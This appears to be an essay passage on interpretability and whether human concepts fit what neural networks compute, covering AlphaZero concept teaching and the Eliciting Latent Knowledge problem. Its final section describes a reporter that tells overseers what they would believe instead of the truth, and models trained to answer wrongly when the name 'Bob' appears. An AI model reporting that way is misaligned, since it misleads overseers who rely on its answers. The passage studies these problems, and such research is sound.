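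Freeborn trained two systems on a small set of Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. The first learned one curve for the planet's longitude over time and another for its latitude. It reproduced Brahe's positions and picked up real patterns, such as the loops that Mars seems to make in the sky. But it gave no value for the eccentricity of the orbit, which measures how far an ellipse departs from a circle. The second system had to make its predictions by way of an ellipse whose shape, size, period and orientation it could adjust. It arrived at an eccentricity of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, and the modern figures are about 0.093 and 687. (An eccentricity of 0.093 puts Mars about a fifth farther from the sun at its farthest than at its nearest.)

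Someone who searched the first system for a state corresponding to "eccentricity" would probably find nothing, however well the system predicted. Freeborn thinks deep learning systems often pick up real regularities but encode them as a patchwork, in variables misaligned with the natural variables of the domain.

The Mars example supports a weaker claim. The second system did better because Freeborn had built Kepler's variables into it, as he acknowledges, so the comparison shows how much the choice of variables matters but gives little evidence of how often large networks find good ones unaided. He also counts the Othello network as a mild case of misalignment, but the mismatch was with the first description people tried, which used the colours, and he grants that "mine" and "yours" suit the game better.

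### Replacing belief and desire

Paul Churchland, writing about brains, proposed the most drastic response to a bad fit in "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981). He argued that folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, is a theory. It includes generalisations, such as that someone who fears that it will rain wants it not to rain, and like any theory it may be false. He thought its record was poor because it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness or learning, has barely changed since the ancient Greeks, and connects badly with the rest of science. He expected neuroscience to replace folk psychology rather than reduce it, as chemists replaced phlogiston.

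The usual reply is that folk psychology predicts behavior too well to be that wrong. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor imagines that a stranger calls from Arizona to invite him to lecture, and he agrees to arrive on Tuesday's three o'clock flight. The stranger can then predict where Fodor will be on Tuesday afternoon, which no physicist could do by studying the particles in his body. Terence Horgan and James Woodward had also argued in 1985 that a theory of action doesn't need to explain sleep too.

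Predictive success doesn't prove that a theory is true. Ptolemaic astronomers predicted the positions of planets quite well with the earth at the centre. But their theory lost to a rival that people could use, and nobody has a rival to folk psychology that the stranger could use to work out when to drive to the airport. This seems reason enough to keep using "belief" to describe people until such a rival exists.

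The reply is weaker for neural networks, because attributing beliefs to them predicts their behaviour less reliably, as with the model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon gave another reason for doubt in 1990. They trained a tiny network to classify 16 sentences, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. Every weight helped to store every sentence, so no part of the network was the belief that dogs have fur. They argued that folk psychology assumes beliefs are separate enough for one to cause an action while another plays no part. They concluded that if people's brains store information as this network does, people have no beliefs.

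Later experiments count against part of this argument. A network's encoding of a single Othello square is spread over many units, yet researchers can change it without changing the encoding of the rest of the board, so a state can be spread out and still have effects of its own. However, those experiments changed activations during a game, whereas Ramsey and his colleagues were writing about what a network stores in its weights. The Eiffel Tower edit suggests that stored information is harder to separate into beliefs.

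### Attitudes made to measure

Chalmers's view is less drastic. His version of propositional interpretability doesn't require AI systems to have exactly the attitudes people have. Researchers can engineer generalised attitudes that keep only part of the role of belief or desire. A thermostat's "goal" of 70 degrees, for example, keeps very little of the role of desire.

Describing a language model might require a concept between belief and acceptance. Suppose that once a user tells the model something, it reasons from that information for the rest of the conversation, in both code and prose, but ignores it in the next conversation. This is not quite belief, nor is it the barrister's acceptance, since the model isn't responding to what is at stake. A researcher could call this state a "premise", define it by this role, and test experimentally whether a certain direction in the model plays that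 role.

The difficulty is in using the results. A person lies when she asserts something she believes to be false. If a model has premises and no beliefs, a finding about its premises doesn't settle whether it lied. Researchers would still have to work out which facts about believers also hold for a system with premises. If they kept calling the state "belief", they would be engaging in the double talk that Nagel criticized in people who redefine "temperature". Chalmers's proposal is good provided that the new attitudes get new names.

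### Words for what machines compute

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, would extend that advice to concepts in general. They assume that human and machine concepts differ, even where they seem to match. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a unit, now known as the sentiment neuron, whose activation tracked whether a text was favourable or unfavourable. Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that what the unit tracks probably differs from what people mean by sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. Researchers like to find human concepts in networks, and they are more likely to stop investigating a unit once it has a familiar label.

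A useful new word also has to be at the right level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, and a listener learns almost nothing from a word as general as "thing". Hewitt and colleagues place a complete account of a network's circuits near the too-detailed extreme and tests of its behaviour near the too-general one.

Hewitt and colleagues add new words to a language model's vocabulary, both to convey human concepts to the model and to help people understand the model's own concepts. The model turns each word into a vector before processing it, so adding a word only requires training one new vector, with the model's weights left unchanged. They trained vectors for human notions of variety and of how long an answer should be, then used the new words in ordinary prompts to control the model's answers. They also trained one for the model's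 own notion of a good answer, to help people find out what the model treats as good.

They consider the objection that existing words are enough because people can always describe a new concept at greater length. They largely accept this, but point out that conversation would be tiresome without the word "house", and that nobody could then form "houseboat" or "courthouse". They also respond to people who expect the gap to close as models improve, arguing that systems with superhuman abilities are likely to widen it.

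A new word such as "sentiment" with a subscript is only a name until people can apply it correctly to new texts without looking at the neuron. Most people who ask about a network also ask in the old vocabulary, such as whether it is being honest. If the answer uses "honest" with a subscript, they still need another bridge principle to link the new word to the old one.

### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

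The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and plays better than any person. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that probes can nevertheless reconstruct many human chess concepts from its activations, though the reconstruction tends to be incomplete. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have.

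AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers took positions in which two late versions of the program disagreed about the best move, and compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with others that it had explored and rejected. They then searched for a direction *v*, with as few non-zero components as possible, such that

*v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ for those along a rejected one. If AlphaZero prefers a plan because it produces more of something, *v* should measure that something. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

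To test whether a direction was useful, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in positions exemplifying that direction, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the directions. They then kept a direction only if they could rebuild it more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's games than from those on human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

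Four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held a world championship title, each tried puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, without labels or explanations in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
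|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did worse on 2 and stayed the same on 3.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better game, whereas the same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

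Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, since it had only four participants. They also say that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves, though they think players of this strength are less open to priming. For comparison, the researchers also trained the early version of AlphaZero on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned much less from these. No control group of grandmasters studied random positions, so it is unclear how much of the grandmasters' improvement came from the particular concepts and how much from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

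The results support teaching machine concepts more than naming them. When the researchers tried to describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle, they produced a mixture of familiar ideas about weaknesses and piece placement, and admitted it was unclear exactly what its examples had in common. The grandmaster who studied it still went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. Ayonrinde has proposed more general methods for teaching machine concepts to people, in a paper that treats interpretability as two-way communication.

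### Are any concepts beyond us?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if it matters to what a network does but nobody could translate it into terms that people understand. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that such concepts are rare or absent. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge and belongs to some suitable class of complexity. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms assume that people can take as much time as they need and use notes, tools and good explanations.

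They argue that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by their internal mechanisms, depends on the weak form of the conjecture, and that researchers in the field should consider changing direction if someone disproves it. They do not argue that the conjecture is true.

It is unclear what would disprove the conjecture. The conjecture is that an explanation exists, so repeatedly failing to find one would not refute it. Even if a mathematician proved that every adequate account of how some network generalises is too long for a person to take in, a defender could answer that the network falls outside the suitable class. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it to others to define that class and a measure of "most". Until someone does, the conjecture risks being true by definition.

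The strong form also depends on what "understand" means. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians understand the method and can check any one case, but nobody can survey all of them. If that counts as understanding, the strong form is fairly plausible, but it would be much less useful to someone who has a week to decide whether a model is safe to release.

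The chess study helps only a little. It suggests that some concepts missing from human play are not alien, but it doesn't show how many are alien. The researchers kept only concepts they could teach to another network, and then tried them on some of the best players in the world.

### The diamond and the photograph

A bad fit between concepts matters most when people rely on a machine for information they can't check. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021), an Alignment Research Center report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, illustrates this problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. A network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions by the vault's machinery, and the owners choose actions whose forecast looks good. If one sequence lets a thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, the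 forecast will still show a diamond. The predictor's activations may well encode the theft, since the theft affects what the camera records, but the owners see only the forecast.

So they train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the predictor's activations. They train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on these cases. A translator finds whatever in the predictor corresponds to the diamond being in the vault and bases its answer on that. A human simulator computes what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that answer. The two reporters agree whenever people are right, but in the case of the photograph, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes.

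The owners can't fix this by adding the photograph to the training examples, because the photograph stands for all the tricks they would fail to notice. If people have labelled some examples wrongly, the simulator will fit the labels better than the translator does. The translator may also be harder to learn. Translating would be easy if one direction in the predictor encoded the diamond's position, but the predictor might model the vault in terms of atoms, or of quantities with no human name. The translator would then need a complicated rule for which combinations of them amount to "the diamond is in the vault". Finding that rule is called ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things and properties a system uses to model the world.

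Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many remedies and looked for a case in which each would fail. Training could penalise complicated reporters, but a reporter that simulates a person might be simpler than one that translates the network's internal states. Training could also penalise slow reporters, but translating might take longer than simulating a person. In 2022 the centre invited outside proposals, received 197 and awarded 32 prizes, but found no solution that would work in the worst case.

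Researchers have since tried several approaches on real models, including Burns's search for consistent directions, which can find a person's opinions instead of the truth. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes on prompts without the name and applied them to prompts with it. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the accuracy lost when Bob appeared, measured by how well it ranked true answers above false ones. On questions harder than those it was trained on, it recovered 75 per cent. So these probes mostly tracked the truth rather than what the model was about to say.

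Alexander Pan and colleagues in 2024, and Adam Karvonen and colleagues in 2025, built something closer to the reporter. They trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. Karvonen's group found that a model trained this way could recover information the other model had learned in fine-tuning, even when that information wasn't in the text the other model was processing.

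Christiano has suggested a way to avoid translating what the predictor represents into human concepts. The owners would check whether it forecasts a picture of a diamond for the usual reasons, and treat an unusual reason as a warning. This needs no bridge principle for "diamond", but it does need a way to tell one reason from another inside the network. It would also raise false alarms whenever a harmless plan was new.

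In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers and the models had learned the concepts from human writing. That makes translation much easier than it might be for the predictor in the vault. Chess would allow a harder test. Researchers could train a reporter on AlphaZero's activations to report who is winning, using only endgames that club players judge correctly, and then test it on endgames that such players misjudge. Computers have solved every position with seven pieces or fewer, so the researchers could check whether the reporter gave the true result or the one a club player would expect.
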